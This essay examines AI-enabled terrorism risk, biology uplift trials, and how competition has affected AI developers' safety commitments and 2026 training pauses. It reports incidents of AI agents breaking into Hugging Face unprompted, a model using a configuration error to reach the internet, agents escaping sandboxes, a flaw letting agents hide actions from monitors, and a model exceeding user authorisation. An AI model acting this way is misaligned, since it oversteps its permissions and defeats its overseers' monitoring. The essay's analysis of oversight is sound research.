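Suppose the first model that could help a small group kill thousands of people appears in January, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. The group can then download the open-weight model in July, whether the first developer was American or Chinese. If a faster race brings the first model forward to the previous October, the group gets the open-weight one in April, and defenders still have only six months to prepare. If open models take 12 months to follow, defenders have twice as long.

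Winning the race helps against terrorism only if the winner uses its lead to protect people or persuades others not to publish. AISI describes the lag before attackers have comparable tools as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

Even that period may be optimistic. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defences against disease would also take longer to prepare than a software update. The lag in biology may differ, since AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber skills.

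### What terrorists have done with AI so far

In 2021 the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute published a survey of 27 experts from government, industry, universities and international organisations. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that 44% thought terrorists were "very likely" to use AI maliciously and the other 56% thought it "somewhat likely". The survey is weak evidence about the danger of mass killing, because it was done before ChatGPT existed and malicious use could include something as minor as writing a leaflet.

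Terrorists have since used AI, but mostly for ordinary purposes. Kempkey and colleagues cite Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, who found that several attackers in 2025 had used AI tools in their planning, including those behind the New Orleans truck attack, the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing and the Palm Springs clinic bombing. There is little evidence that AI made any of these attacks more destructive. Kempkey and colleagues also cite David Wells, who examined the publicly known cases up to September 2025 and found none in which generative AI seemed to have given terrorists an ability that would have been hard to get elsewhere.

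European police data for 2024 show the same pattern. Attackers used arson 22 times, bombs 11 times, knives 8 times and guns 6 times, while generative AI appeared in propaganda and hate speech. This record covers terrorists' use of models from 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. It also omits any AI use that investigators missed.

### How much AI helps beginners in biology

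Researchers call the amount by which an AI raises a person's success at a task "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions each over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

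The volunteers attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

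The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so it does not show that AI makes no difference.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), although this difference could be due to chance. More of them also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the main result was known. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

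The volunteers may not have got the most out of the AI. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show manual techniques. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task of choosing pieces of DNA.

AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts also took, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Together, the two studies suggest that AI can answer a beginner's questions long before it can make the beginner competent in a laboratory.

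In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with new models that summer, though neither company claimed to have proved the danger.

Anthropic's later findings are more worrying. In its September 2026 report, the company described its models as approaching or exceeding expert performance on challenging scientific tasks, according to Scripps News. But the cases behind that report involved trained scientists, and a model that speeds up their research may still be of limited use to an amateur. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not show how much the newer models would help a beginner, because it used models that were more than a year older.

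### Whether terrorists mainly lack knowledge

Many researchers doubt that better information would make terrorists much more dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Many groups also do not want mass killing, because they depend on local people for recruits and money. A group that does want it still needs materials, equipment and an organisation that can keep a secret. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and the money, but its biological attacks failed.

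Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity.

If AI led to 50% more attempted attacks and made each one 40% more likely to succeed, expected harm would roughly double (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1), even if successful attacks were no more severe than before. If severity also doubled, expected harm would be more than four times its original level.

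They see a "realistic possibility" that AI help with planning will soon raise the number of attempts and the chance of success. On the British intelligence scale they use, that phrase means about 40–50%. They think an increase in severity is unlikely for now. As AI agents improve, they expect the number of attempts and the chance of success to rise, and see a realistic possibility that severity will too. These are estimates of whether each factor will rise at all, so even a small increase would count.

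The objection about organisation may weaken. A plotter who asks other people for advice risks meeting an informer, whereas an AI can answer follow-up questions without anyone else learning of the plan. One person could then attempt something that used to require a group. If that person runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company can see the conversation either.

Practical skill is harder to download. Kempkey and colleagues think fighters learn it mainly in wars, by finding out what works against a real enemy. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. So far, people have brought home skills like these, but not advanced AI. A group with both would be more dangerous than a beginner with a chatbot.

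Obtaining materials remains the strongest limit on biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. An AI cannot by itself get past the checks on people who buy dangerous chemicals, or carry a device into a guarded building. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test whether AI would help people obtain materials or equipment, because the researchers gave the volunteers a working laboratory and everything else they needed.

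This limit mostly does not apply to cyberattacks, since an attacker needs only computers and a way in. Anthropic claimed in its report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and the cyber-range results partly support this for small, badly defended networks. A terrorist group that downloads an open-weight model will therefore probably be able to harm a poorly protected hospital or town council well before it can make a biological weapon.

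## Whether competition has shortened developers' safety work

How soon terrorists can download a dangerous AI model depends partly on how carefully AI companies test and guard their best systems. Formal models predict that close rivals will cut these precautions. Evidence that real companies have done so could include shorter tests, weaker commitments, releases despite warnings, or decisions that a company justified by citing a competitor.

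Each of these signs can mislead. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic raised the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. That may be true, and nothing links the change to a rival. Sometimes a developer does name a competitor as its reason, but executives can also blame competitors for something they wanted to do anyway.

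### Rushed tests and launches

Google had been developing chatbots for years without releasing one to the public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, four months later. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees had urged the company not to launch Bard, and that Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance work, had overruled her team's finding that it was not ready. Gennai said she had passed the matter to senior colleagues, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google's conduct changed soon after a rival succeeded, which is fairly good evidence that competition hurried the company, although a chatbot could do little serious harm in 2023.

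In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Eight people familiar with the tests described them as less thorough than before. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that it had automated much of the work. Even so, a test lasting a few days might well miss some dangerous abilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of that model's were discovered only after two months.

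### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has given the most explicit reason for weakening a commitment. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

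Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company loosened its promise because it expected rivals to be careless, much as a state in a trust dilemma races because it expects its rival to race.

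Rivalry was not the only reason for the change. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. It also cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic would have had these testing and security problems even without rivals.

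The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its models in some circumstances, most of which depend on what its competitors do. The first three rows of the table come from the policy, and the last row covers the remaining case.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
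| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The race models predict the most danger in a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop development in that situation.

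People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's post on the EA Forum, says the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter quoted an early description of such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed" until their safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that as including an unstated exception for when rivals are careless.

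Other developers had already written such exceptions into their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so OpenAI may drop the 2025 clause.

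A weaker promise does not necessarily lead to less safety work. Anthropic's new policy also requires regular public reports on risk and, for its most capable models, outside review. The change began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

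A few days earlier, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had suggested that Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

The old approach would have required Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place before continuing past such a threshold. The new one requires a delay only if the company is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model that month.

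### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down in 2026 despite the competition. By August, Siegler thought the leading companies were behaving like racing drivers behind a safety car, although they had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

The main cause was an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents had chosen the target themselves.

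OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found less serious break-ins by its own models, announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

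In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws.

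In an earlier pilot review, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

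OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. A newer version was out by 26 November, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*, so customers waited at most about eight weeks longer for a new Astra. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

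These decisions show that a company can stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of OpenAI's second pause, and OpenAI did not rush to resume training that week. But most of the pauses followed an incident. After its agents have attacked another company, a developer faces investigations and angry customers, so even one that cared only about profit might stop. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how much time companies will spend on dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

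Anthropic's latest delay is the main exception. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's 30 November announcement. The company had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

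Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security is still inadequate in January.

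Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Even so, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

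The delay is also small compared with how much AI development has sped up. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that doubled its pace but stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 77% more progress than the year before.

### Calls to slow down together

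In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its central claim was that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories wanted everybody to have that option and were not asking their own employers to stop alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

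He proposed three steps. Each developer would give independent evaluators continuous access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second needs government support, partly because competition law may bar rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop their products.

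Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. President Trump refused outright, repeating that whoever wins AI wins, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House accord with six companies.

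In November Amodei went further and called for a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a model, submit to outside tests and limit how fast AI improves itself. It would also let regulators block a dangerous system. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. OpenAI had also suggested that developers publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, so that everyone could see how fast the others were advancing.

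Competition may weaken even outside evaluation, the step that needed no agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also removed details from METR's published findings about Anthropic's speed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He may be right about the danger, but the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check.

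Some critics see the calls as self-interested. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and the leading companies might benefit from rules that preserved their current ranking. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has compared Anthropic's warnings with its conduct. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces his list, which includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biology, the delay of an earlier model and the dispute with the Pentagon.

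### China as a reason not to stop

American developers also cite competition from China, which an agreement among themselves would not bind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against a pause partly on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. Such statements show that fear of China limits how much some executives say they would slow down, but they are not evidence that China is racing.

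Companies have cited competition with China to ask for very different things. A photographer at Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate hearing captured his notes, which included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the AI race to China unless developers could train on copyrighted work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2023 that technology companies were using the supposed race with China to resist regulation, and the variety of the companies' requests supports that view.

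The criticism fits Amodei less well, because he cites China while asking for laws that would bind his own company. He also wants stricter controls on chip exports, which would slow China without requiring American developers to skip any tests. But thezvi argues that Amodei's reasoning works only against a pause that excludes China, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to keep China down and preserve American dominance. Americans who want both countries to slow down while the United States stays ahead can expect that response.

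A similar argument applies between American companies. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that AI had about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic built it quickly, but only 60% if a rival did. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every developer may think itself more careful than the others, and if each reasons this way, none of them stops.

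### What developers would do without rivals

Nobody can tell from the record how much competition has reduced developers' safety work, because nobody can observe the same company building the same model without competitors. A developer without rivals might have had less money for safety research and less reason to worry about its reputation.

Competition sometimes leads developers to add precautions. Anthropic introduced the first version of its policy in 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Altman matched the promise on evaluators almost at once. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He believes the leading company can do this most effectively, which gives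 Anthropic a reason to keep racing, but he concedes that a company that is behind can also do it to some extent.

Two numbers from Amodei's November proposals come closest to measuring how much competition has shortened safety work. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If he considers the longer period necessary for safety, Anthropic is waiting 46 to 76 days less than it should while no law requires its rivals to wait. This difference may overstate the effect of competition, since he calls the 14-day rule an experiment and may have asked Congress for more than he expects to get.

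Anthropic's handling of its earlier model, Mythos, suggests that a company with a larger lead might hold a model back. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, when, according to Amodei, it was several months ahead. He says the wait probably used up "a significant chunk" of that lead.
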